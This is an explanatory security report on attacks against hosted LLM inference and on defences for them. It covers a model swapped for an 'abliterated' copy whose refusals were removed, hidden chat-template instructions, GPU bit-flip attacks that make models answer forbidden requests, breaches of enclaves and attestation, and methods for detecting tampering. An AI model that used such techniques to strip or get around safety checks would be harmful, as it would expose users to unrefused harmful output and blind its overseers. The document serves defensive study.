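Another fault let a single client nearly halt a vLLM server. Zhao and colleagues had eight clients send ordinary requests to a small model on an H100 GPU. A ninth client then sent valid but unusually demanding requests, one at a time, for 47 minutes.

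| Period | Ordinary requests that got a first token | Median time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 3,618 | 12.1 milliseconds |
| During | 16 | 18.8 seconds |
| After | 3,552 | 12.2 milliseconds |

For the 16 requests that got a first token, the median wait was about 1,550 times longer than before. (The paper's figure of 1,361 doesn't match these medians.) After those 16, no ordinary request received anything until the attack stopped, so the median understates the damage. The server stayed up and reported no errors.

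In a similar run, the researchers traced how the operating system allocated CPU time. The demanding request created extra CPU work at every step, and the operating system repeatedly paused the engine's central process, leaving the GPU idle. Every user's request depends on that process, so they all stopped together. Fairer scheduling inside the engine wouldn't solve this, because the scheduler can't run while its own process is paused.

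Limiting each client's concurrent requests wouldn't have stopped this attack either, because the client never had more than one running. Operators can restrict request settings that create unusually large workloads and cancel requests that run too long. They should also send a short test prompt at regular intervals, because a check of only whether the server is running would have passed for the entire 47 minutes.

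## Swapped and tampered models

A server can pass its health checks and answer fluently while running the wrong model. This happened in November 2026 at Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open AI models. According to the company's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), an intruder replaced one of its deployments of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with an "abliterated" copy, one altered to stop refusing harmful requests. The altered copy answered every request to that deployment for 53 hours.

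Prime Intellect later tested the altered weights:

| Test | What it measures | Original model | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | No change | No change |
| τ-bench | Use of tools by AI agents | No change | No change |
| JailbreakBench | Refusal of harmful requests | 98 of 100 refused | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | Refusal of harmful requests | 304 of 313 refused | 2 of 313 |
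| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | 198 of 240 refused | 0 of 240 |

A customer who monitored the service with science questions would have seen nothing wrong. A single harmful answer also wouldn't have been strong evidence that the model had been changed, since the original model failed to refuse 42 of the HarmBench prompts too.

The intruder didn't have to train anything because the altered weights were already public. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* explains. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "abliterated" and "uncensored", and people downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. A limit on outgoing traffic can stop someone from stealing weights, but it doesn't prevent a swap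 because the new weights enter the data centre as incoming traffic.

It is not publicly known how the intruder got in. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) quotes an email from OpenRouter, which had been sending customers to the endpoint, saying that "an attacker with administrative access made the swap". That leaves open whether the intruder got this access through a stolen password, a flaw in an engine or something else. NEAR AI's break-in also happened in November, but neither Prime Intellect nor Faisal connects the two.

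Prime Intellect found no evidence that the intruder had recorded prompts, taken keys or reached other systems. It says it recovered every version of a proxy program the intruder had used, and examined the disks and memory of every machine involved. That is unusually specific support for such a statement, but the investigation was still open and no outsider has published a check of the findings. The company hasn't said how many requests the altered copy answered. It advised customers who depended on the model's refusals to review their outputs from those days.

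### Changing the template or the settings

An attacker can also change a model's answers by editing the chat template, without replacing hundreds of gigabytes of weights. A sentence added to the template reaches the model in every conversation, but users never see it. It could tell the model to recommend a certain product or leave out warnings. An altered template could also drop text, such as the operator's safety instructions. Because templates can contain conditions, the added sentence might appear only when a conversation mentions a particular company, and a tester who never mentions that company would see normal answers.

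The closest public cases involve system prompts, the instructions placed before the user's first message. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot ran on X with altered system prompts because of rogue employees or faulty updates. These changes came from inside the company, but an intruder who could edit the template could do much the same. Someone who corrupts a shared prefix cache can have a similar effect on some users without editing any file.

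Sampling settings are only a few numbers. The most important is the temperature T, which controls how the engine converts logits z into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

An attacker who raises the sampling temperature makes the model less reliable without changing its weights or template. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the better one's logit is higher by 1. The engine picks the better token 88 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 73 percent at 1, and 62 percent at 2.

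A customer would have trouble telling this from an ordinary business decision. Providers choose their own default temperatures, penalties for repeated words and cut-offs for unlikely tokens, often without documenting them. Asking for a specific temperature doesn't always help. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) probed 36 endpoints that served two open models and found that six appeared to ignore the requested temperature.

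### Flipping bits in GPU memory

The smallest change an attacker can make to a model is to a single bit. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges arranged in rows, and repeatedly activating one row drains some charge from the rows beside it. If a program does this often enough before the chip refreshes the charges, a 0 in a neighbouring row can become a 1, or the reverse. This is called a Rowhammer attack, and it lets a program change data it has no permission to write. The attacker has to run their own program on the victim's GPU, so a customer who can only send chat requests can't do it.

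The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight w in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. For most values,

w = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f / 1024)

Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies a small weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes a weight by at most 0.1 percent.

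Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to carry out this attack on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, with its error correction turned off. After about 30 hours on each of four memory banks, they had flipped eight bits. They then placed the weights of five image-recognition models on some of these vulnerable bits. In the worst of 50 attempts per model, one flip in the highest exponent bit reduced accuracy from 57 to 80 percent, depending on the model, to about 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Flips in the fraction bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

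A model that has become useless is easy to notice, but an attacker could cause subtler changes by choosing which bits to flip. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier attack, *PrisonBreak*, that made language models answer forbidden requests by flipping at most 25 chosen bits.

GPUBreach uses bit flips to change the tables that control which parts of GPU memory a program may access, which lets the attacker's program read and write all of it. The researchers used this access to replace one instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for the matrix arithmetic that models depend on. The same five image models fell to about 0.1 percent accuracy, and their running time changed by less than 7 percent. The weights were unchanged, so comparing them with a known copy would not have revealed the tampering.

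Both experiments needed error-correcting memory turned off. NVIDIA recommends keeping it on, but some cloud companies leave it off by default on these cards because it uses about 6 percent of the memory and slows some work by up to 10 percent. The cards appear to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. This corrects any single bit flip and detects two, but three flips together can look like a single error, which the hardware then miscorrects without raising an alarm.

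With so few flips, two were very unlikely to fall in the same 16 bytes. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this could no longer be assumed, by activating the rows next to the target far more often than the decoy rows used to divert the chip's defenses. The paper's comparison includes two other attacks, GeForge and GDDRHammer.

| Attack | GPU | Flips per gigabyte, error correction off |
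|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

In four banks of an A6000 with error correction on, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct. These came about once an hour, and each stopped every program on the card until a reset. Another error went undetected. After about four days of preparation, the researchers used such errors to take full control of the host machine. They didn't tamper with a model in this experiment, but an attacker with that much control could replace any model on the machine.

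Error correction is still worth the overhead, because it fixes single flips and turns most double flips into a visible crash. The large servers that run leading models may be safer because they mostly use a different type of memory, called HBM. Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor produced flips in the HBM cards that the researchers tested, but other attack patterns might.

### Repeating the same test prompts

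Customers of a hosted model usually see only its answers, so they have to test those. The simplest method is to send the same prompts regularly and look for changes in the answers.

A few well-chosen prompts would have been enough to detect the swap at Prime Intellect. Suppose a customer sends five JailbreakBench prompts and raises an alarm if the model refuses fewer than three. Given the refusal rates in the first table, and assuming the answers are independent, the customer would get a false alarm or miss the swap in fewer than one test in 10,000. The same prompts would probably not show whether a model had become worse at arithmetic. A provider might also block an account that keeps sending harmful requests.

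Chauvin and colleagues designed a test that doesn't depend on guessing what has changed. It uses prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near zero, the engine nearly always picks the token with the highest logit, so a small change to the model rarely shows if one token is clearly ahead. If two are tied, the same small change can break the tie. The test has three steps:

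1. Send many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that produce different first tokens.
2. Send the chosen prompts many more times and record how often each token appears.
3. Repeat this later and compare the proportions.

Finding suitable prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services tested. The method was used on 131 live endpoints from 34 providers. In laboratory tests with small, known changes, it was about as accurate as methods that need log-probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

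Frequent testing requires a strict threshold for raising an alarm. If two tokens are equally likely, ten answers from an unchanged model will all agree with probability 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.2 percent. A customer who tested one such prompt every hour and raised an alarm whenever all ten answers agreed would get about 17 false alarms a year.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, since new GPUs, a different compiler or a routing mistake can all change a model's outputs. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the faults. At the peak, they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so a set of ten test requests would have had about a 17 percent chance of missing the affected servers entirely. Repeated prompts can't detect a swap that happened before the first test.

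Log-probabilities make monitoring cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. There was no independent record of when the models had changed, so the error rate in live use is unknown. Many providers don't offer log-probabilities, which makes their models harder to copy but also harder for customers to check.

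### Comparing answers with a reference copy

If a service hosts an open model, a customer can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the service's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test in which the customer generates many answers to each prompt with the local copy and finds where the service's answer ranks among them. If the service runs the same model, its answer should be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a ranking with 100 local answers. If the service's answers cluster at one end, the models probably differ.

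Honest services can fail such a test because they use different settings. Mei and colleagues therefore try to cancel out the settings before looking for a substitute. Their copy reads each of the service's answers and calculates how surprising every token is, s = −log P(token). A token with a probability of 50 percent has a surprise of 0.7, and one with 0.1 percent has 6.9. The score for an answer is

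z = Σ (s − H) / √(Σ σ²)

where H is the average surprise the copy would expect at each position and σ² is its variance. The method first chooses the temperature at which the scores of all the answers average roughly zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many, for example more than 5 in 200. The researchers set this limit by running the honest model under 16 to 19 common configurations.

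Researchers tested 26 ordinary endpoints that they classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each. To measure detection, they simulated a provider that answers 10 percent of requests with another model.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Caught with 200 short answers | Caught with 200 long answers | Caught with 400 long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
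| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 33% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% | 0% |

The test works well for unrelated models but can miss an older version of the same one. Two earlier methods, including the rank test, caught none of the 10 percent substitutions in short answers once Mei and colleagues had loosened the methods' limits to allow for honest settings. The researchers adapted those methods themselves, which may have made them less effective, but honest settings also caused errors in the researchers' own test. It falsely flagged the Qwen developer's endpoint in 27 percent of short-answer audits when they left repetition penalties out of the permitted configurations.

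A dishonest provider can exploit each allowance the test makes for honest ones. The test cancels out temperature by design, so it can't reliably detect an attacker who changes only that. It also rarely detected heavy quantization, which a customer who paid for full precision would probably want to know about. It flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights in at most 1.3 percent of short-answer audits. In long-answer audits, it never flagged the 4-bit Qwen endpoints, and it flagged the 4-bit Gemma endpoints at rates from 2 to 53 percent. The test was better at detecting an added system prompt on one Qwen endpoint, which it flagged in 79 percent of short-answer audits and 99 percent of long-answer audits.

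The study didn't include a model with its refusals removed. Its prompts were mostly everyday conversations, code and mathematics, which such a model may answer much like the original. The test might have missed the Prime Intellect swap unless someone added prompts that the original would refuse.

The reference copy also has to be the right version. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists two official sets of weights, from September and October 2026, with the same architecture, settings and tokenizer. The later version scores higher on several tests and writes shorter answers. A customer with the September weights could mistake an honest provider's update for a swap. Customers can't make this comparison for a closed model such as Claude, because they have no copy of the weights.

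Dishonest providers can also adapt to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that quantize the model, swap the model for a random share of requests, recognise well-known test questions and answer them with the real model, or limit the information they return. Prompts from the customer's own work are harder to recognise than public benchmark questions.

### Recomputing the answers

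A trusted machine can instead repeat the calculation behind a sample of answers, using the same weights, settings and random seed, and compare the tokens. Rinberg and colleagues proposed this to detect stolen weights hidden in answers, but this kind of comparison can also reveal a substitute model.

If a provider swaps a share ρ of requests and the checker recomputes n random answers, the chance of missing every swapped one is

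(1 − ρ)ⁿ

If 10 percent of answers come from a swapped model, checking 30 answers leaves a 4 percent chance of missing every swapped one, and checking 50 leaves a 0.5 percent chance. At Prime Intellect, every answer from the affected deployment came from the altered copy, so checking a handful of that deployment's answers would probably have been enough to detect the swap.

This calculation assumes that the checker recognises every swapped answer it examines, but the checker also has to tolerate rounding mismatches in honest answers. Suppose, for illustration, that honest hardware changes 1 percent of tokens and a quantized copy changes 3 percent. In a 100-token answer, the difference between one mismatch and three could easily be chance. Over 10,000 tokens, the difference between about 100 and 300 is clear. The check would also flag an honest provider that had quantized the model without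 saying so, and the mismatches alone wouldn't distinguish that from an attack.

The main obstacle is that the provider has to cooperate by recording seeds and settings. An intruder with administrator access could send genuine answers to the checker and different ones to customers, so the checker should collect its samples where customers receive them, for example at the gateway. It should also recompute answers from the customer's original messages. If it starts from tokens the server produced with an altered template, the recomputed answer will match and the tampering will go unnoticed.

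### Choosing what to test

Each check detects only changes in what it measures, so operators and customers have to decide which changes would hurt them most.

| Change | Hashes of the weight files | Science and coding tests | Refusal prompts | Comparison with a reference copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed from the weights | Detected | Missed at Prime Intellect | Detected | Depends on the prompts |
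| Sentence added to the template | Missed | Usually missed | Only if it affects refusals | Often detected |
| Moderately higher temperature | Missed | Perhaps | Usually missed | Missed by API-TAIL |
| Flipped exponent bit in GPU memory | Missed | Detected if accuracy collapses | Perhaps | Probably detected |
| Altered GPU code | Missed | Detected if accuracy collapses | Perhaps | Probably detected |

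Operators should compare hashes of the weights, template and settings on a machine that an intruder on the model server can't control. Attestation can make this check harder to fake. Customers can't inspect the files, so they need test prompts that reflect how they use the model. A company that runs a public chatbot for teenagers needs prompts that the model should refuse, while one that extracts figures from invoices would learn more from a few invoices whose totals it already knows.

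## Hardware enclaves, attestation and isolation between users

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, is meant to stop the owner of a machine from reading the prompts and weights in its memory. Comparing files and testing answers can reveal tampering, but they can't prevent this kind of access. A TEE can also give a remote customer signed evidence of which software the machine loaded.

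### One enclave across processor and GPU

Cloud companies run their customers' virtual machines under a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read all of those machines' memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are designed to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory of a "confidential" virtual machine with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never receive. An operator can run a whole model server inside a confidential virtual machine.

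The GPU has its own memory, which the processor's encryption doesn't cover. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the enclave to the GPU, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. The GPU starts in a protected state, and the hardware encrypts the link between the GPU and the processor, as well as the connections between GPUs on a machine with several. An administrator who copies the virtual machine's memory or records the traffic on these links gets only encrypted data.

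Everything inside the enclave still has to be trustworthy. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that the confidential virtual machine has full rights to configure the GPU. An intruder who takes over that virtual machine can therefore probably also reach the data on the GPU.

### What attestation proves

Customers can't see whether a server really uses an enclave, so they need evidence from the hardware. Attestation provides it in four steps:

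1. Measurement. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes each piece of software and adds the result to a running fingerprint, r(new) = H( r(old), H(component) ). Changing any measured component changes the final value.
2. Signature. The processor's attestation software puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified. The report can also include a public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave. The GPU produces a separate signed report.
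3. Check. The customer's program verifies the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the value it expects, which a provider can publish along with its source code.
4. Release of keys. The GPU releases its session keys only after the evidence passes the check. The customer can then encrypt prompts so that only the enclave can read them. A company that rents hardware for a private model can likewise keep its weights encrypted and send the decryption key only to an enclave that passes.

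A customer used to need two services to check the attestation reports from the processor and the GPU. Intel and NVIDIA now offer a combined check for TDX processors and H100 GPUs.

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip loaded certain software. It doesn't show whether the software has flaws, where the chip is, or whether the customer's connection leads to that chip. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research on relay attacks led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. In these attacks, a client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data to an attacker's machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

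Enclave services also need to protect the model's answer on its way back to the user. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a weakness in Venice, a reseller of enclave-based AI services. Customers encrypt their prompts to the enclave, but the key for encrypting the answer travels outside that encryption, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. An insider or intruder at Venice could substitute a different key and read the answers, even though the enclave would pass attestation. Volunteers had missed this weakness in four reviews, including one by Miller.

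### The NEAR AI break-in

NEAR AI sells access to models that run in enclaves and promises that nobody outside the enclave, including its own staff, can see a request. In November 2026, an intruder got inside the enclave by exploiting SGLang.

SGLang has a control function for replacing a running model's weights. According to Miller, this function turns the data it receives back into running code, so SGLang's developers intended operators to protect it with an administrator password. NEAR AI never set one. The company's own proxy was supposed to block outside requests to the function, but a flaw let one through. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used both weaknesses to run code on an inference server.

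The enclave's hardware still kept the host out, but the engine has to work with readable prompts, and the attacker was now inside the engine. NEAR AI acknowledges that the intruder could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode, but doesn't say whether the intruder did. Attestation probably wouldn't have warned customers, because the measurement covers the software loaded at startup and wouldn't change when somebody injected code later.

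The confirmed thefts were from other systems that the attacker reached from the server. The attacker took the names and email addresses of about 100 users of a discontinued chat product, and chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older deployment that had no enclave. Two customers' API keys were also exposed in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored conversations from the chat product. It has replaced its credentials and fixed the SGLang flaw on all its inference servers.

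Customers of other companies may have been affected too. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, runs some chats on the GLM 5.3 Flash model in NEAR AI's enclaves. As of 10 November, NEAR AI hadn't said whether the breached server had handled any of those chats, or whether the company had contacted the people whose requests passed through that server.

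NEAR AI reported the flaw to SGLang's developers but didn't publish a CVE number or a list of affected versions. As of early December, no SGLang advisory or CVE appears to be tied to the incident. The closest match is CVE-2026-15976, the weight-loading flaw that CERT/CC described in July. That flaw concerns weights read from files, whereas Miller describes a function that unpacks data sent to it, so the two could be separate flaws.

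Without a version number to check, operators can set an administrator key and block SGLang's control functions at a gateway. The key alone may not be enough, because in CVE-2026-15977 a server with only an administrator key returned its API keys to anyone who asked for its settings. CERT/CC also describes CVE-2026-15978, in which two functions of a server without any keys let a stranger copy all the model's weights. Running such a server in an enclave wouldn't prevent this, because SGLang itself would be sending the weights out.

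### Who checks the evidence

NEAR AI publishes the code and configuration of its enclaves, so outsiders had a chance to find the problem first. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September it noted that only the proxy protected them. It missed that one of the functions could run code and that the proxy had a flaw. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025, and of no provider whose bug bounty covers that software.

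Public evidence is therefore useful, but someone has to examine it for flaws. Customers who only check that a fingerprint matches the published one would not detect a missing password, because the published configuration lacked it too.

A provider may also advertise an enclave without using it properly. According to Miller, the three providers that OpenRouter removed in November were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala offers only enclave-based services, but its breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave, and the attacker came in through a monitoring dashboard. A developer had already reported similar problems at Phala. Miller believes a properly used enclave would have stopped this attack. Phala's case supports checking attestation on every connection, although NEAR AI's case shows that a server can pass the check and still be vulnerable.

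### Whether attestation would catch a swapped model

Attestation can reveal a swapped model only if the measurement covers the weights and someone checks it. Weights are usually too large to be part of the software image, so the server loads them from a disk or network store after it starts. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting the properties of generative models, assumes that an attacker can change anything outside the enclave, including the disk. If the measured software loads whatever model it finds in a folder, the original and an altered copy produce the same measurement.

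An operator can close this gap by including the expected hash of the weights in the measured software. The loader hashes the files as it reads them into the enclave and stops if they don't match. To run a different model, an intruder would have to replace the expected hash or remove the check, and either change would alter the fingerprint. At 2 gigabytes per second, hashing a 1,000-gigabyte model would add about eight minutes to start-up. The same method works for the chat template and sampling settings, which are far smaller.

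With this in place, attestation could have exposed the swap at Prime Intellect to any customer who checked. Customers who connect through a gateway need the gateway to pass on the evidence or check it for them. Customers also need to know which hash is correct. They can hash an open model's published weights themselves, but for a private model they can only confirm that the hash matches the one the company announced.

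The check also has to cover changes after start-up. SGLang's function for updating weights would let someone replace the model in memory after the loader had verified the files. An operator who relies on attestation should disable that function or make it verify new weights.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

All these checks depend on the chip's signing key staying secret. Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone with physical access can get around this protection with cheap equipment. The attacker places an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module to record or interfere with the traffic between them.

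| Attack | Published | Memory type | What the interposer does | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Records encrypted data | Steals an attestation key from Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory | Gets around memory protection |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Records encrypted data | Forges Intel reports and steals keys from an AMD enclave |
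| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Discards chosen writes | Forges Intel reports and disturbs AMD enclaves |

TEE.fail exploits the way server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognise a value without decrypting it. When the attestation software signs a report, it splits a secret number into small pieces and looks each one up in a table. An attacker who has recorded the encrypted form of every table entry can tell which entry each lookup uses. If each piece has 4 bits, the table has 16 entries, and 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number. The attacker can then calculate the signing key from this number and the signature.

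Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, watched a memory module with equipment they built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. They also needed control of the machine's operating system to steer the secret data to that module. They obtained the key of an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date, and could use it to sign reports for software that wasn't running in an enclave. They could also present a GPU report from another computer as their own, so they didn't have to break NVIDIA's key. In one test, a chat interface for a language model passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

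A forged attestation report is especially dangerous for private weights. The company that owns them would check the report, accept it and send the decryption key to the attacker's machine. Limits on outgoing traffic wouldn't stop this, because the company would be sending the key on purpose.

In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a board that makes selected writes to memory disappear, without needing to recognise any of the data. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, so it can't tell that the data is out of date. On Intel's TDX, they used this to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forge its reports. The board runs at the memory's normal speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. The attacker must also control the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD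 SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

The chip makers don't regard such attacks as flaws they have to fix. Intel (2025) says TEE.fail is out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations for the same reason. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't update the memory encryption in current processors. For Battering RAM, Intel recommends an integrity-checking mode on its newer chips and advises customers to check how well a machine is physically protected.

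That advice is hard to follow. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a June 2026 post by an engineer at Ritual, a company building an enclave-based network, points out that a TDX report from Google's cloud contains no signature from Google. Someone could run Google's published firmware at home and get a report that looks the same. Intel has designed a way for a data centre's owner to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools weren't available when the engineer wrote the post. Customers could instead accept only processors they know are in secure buildings.

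Interposers are a small risk at a large data centre with guards and cameras. The risk is serious if a stranger owns the machine, so enclaves give the least protection to customers who use them because they distrust the machine's owner.

An administrator may not need physical access to the machine to attack an enclave. Researchers published several software attacks on AMD's enclaves in 2026. In *Mior* (2026), a malicious hypervisor interferes with the start-up of the memory protections, and can then read and change an enclave's memory or forge its reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. *SKYFALL* (CVE-2026-40671) recovers enclave data left in the processor's cache. These attacks matter more to most cloud customers than interposers do, because someone who has broken into the host over a network could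 use them.

### An engine that never sees the prompt

In the NEAR AI incident, the engine was inside the enclave and could read every request, so better hardware would not have prevented the incident. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker may already control the engine, and propose keeping all readable data away from it.

The researchers demonstrated what such an attacker can do to other users by taking over a version of vLLM older than 0.8.0 through a known code-execution flaw, CVE-2025-24357. They replaced the function that looks up where each request's KV cache is stored with one that always returned the location of the first request's cache. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves at the same time, the server greeted both as Alice. The GPU ran only its normal programs, but the engine had pointed them to the wrong user's data.

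GIFT adds a small program called the monitor, which holds the users' keys and is the only software that can operate the GPUs. A request goes through these steps:

1. The user's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts each one with that user's key.
2. The engine schedules and batches the encrypted tokens as usual, then asks the monitor to run a GPU program on them.
3. The monitor checks the request, decrypts the tokens and sends them to the GPU.
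4. The monitor encrypts each result with its owner's key before the engine receives it.

This works because the engine mostly decides where data goes and has little need to read it. If a compromised engine labels Alice's tokens as Bob's, the monitor tries to decrypt them with Bob's key and fails. Each token is encrypted together with a random number, so the same word produces different ciphertext each time, which prevents the kind of matching that TEE.fail exploits.

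The monitor has 5,600 lines of code, compared with 146,000 in vLLM and 2.4 million in PyTorch, so it is much easier to review. However, a flaw in it could expose every user's data.

### Tracking who owns GPU memory

Encryption can't separate users on the GPU, where the data has to be readable. The monitor therefore records which user owns each section of GPU memory and which sections hold the model's weights. Before it runs a GPU program, it uses a rule describing how data will flow through the program to check that all the user data contributing to each result has the same owner. That user then owns the result. In the demonstration, the program would combine Bob's tokens with Alice's cache, so the monitor would refuse to run it. The monitor also refuses to read memory with no recorded owner, which might contain data from an earlier request.

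Tracking every number separately would be far too slow. Shi and colleagues describe a program that adds a fixed list of values to each row of a table with B rows and H columns. A conventional tracker would need 7 × B × H operations. Because each row belongs to one user, GIFT needs only 2 × B + 1. With 100 rows and 5,000 columns, that is 201 operations instead of 3.5 million. The monitor performs these operations on the CPU while the GPU is still running earlier work.

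The researchers wrote rules for 29 families of GPU programs and used an automated tool to check that each program had no data flows outside its rule. Each new program still requires some manual work. If a program's source code isn't available, people have to infer its rule by testing, which may miss some flows.

An extended version, GIFT-CC, runs the monitor in an enclave to also protect users from the cloud provider. The engine stays outside the enclave, so an intruder who took it over would see only encrypted requests. Users still rely on attestation to confirm that the monitor is genuine, so a forged report would defeat this version too.

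### What GIFT costs and leaves out

Shi and colleagues measured the largest loss of throughput on vLLM and on DistServe, a research engine that separates prefill from decode.

| Comparison | vLLM | DistServe |
|---|---|---|
| GIFT against an unprotected engine | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| GIFT-CC against an engine without an enclave | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| GIFT-CC against the same engine in an enclave | 1.7% | 2.4% |

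With speculative decoding, the throughput loss reached 10.7 percent for GIFT-CC because this method moves more data between the processor and the GPU. That loss is modest for a service with sensitive data. But the GIFT-CC tests used a single H100 and models of at most 32 billion weights, so the loss for a large model spread over many GPUs is unknown.

The table may also understate how much throughput a service would lose if it depends on sharing cached text between users. Shi and colleagues don't list prefix caching among the features they switched on, and GIFT's rule that private data has only one owner seems to prevent such sharing.

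Some engine features, such as detecting tool calls in an answer or downloading an image from a link in the prompt, need readable text and can't work with encrypted tokens. Developers would have to move these features to the user's device or into the monitor, and every addition to the monitor makes it harder to review.

GIFT doesn't try to prevent side-channel attacks such as cache timing, or denial of service, so a compromised engine could stop scheduling a user's requests. It also doesn't guarantee correct answers. The engine still arranges the encrypted tokens, so an intruder could probably drop or reorder parts of a user's own prompt. Shi and colleagues assume that users will notice badly wrong answers, which is optimistic given the fluent but wrong arithmetic that vLLM produced in the GRIEF study.
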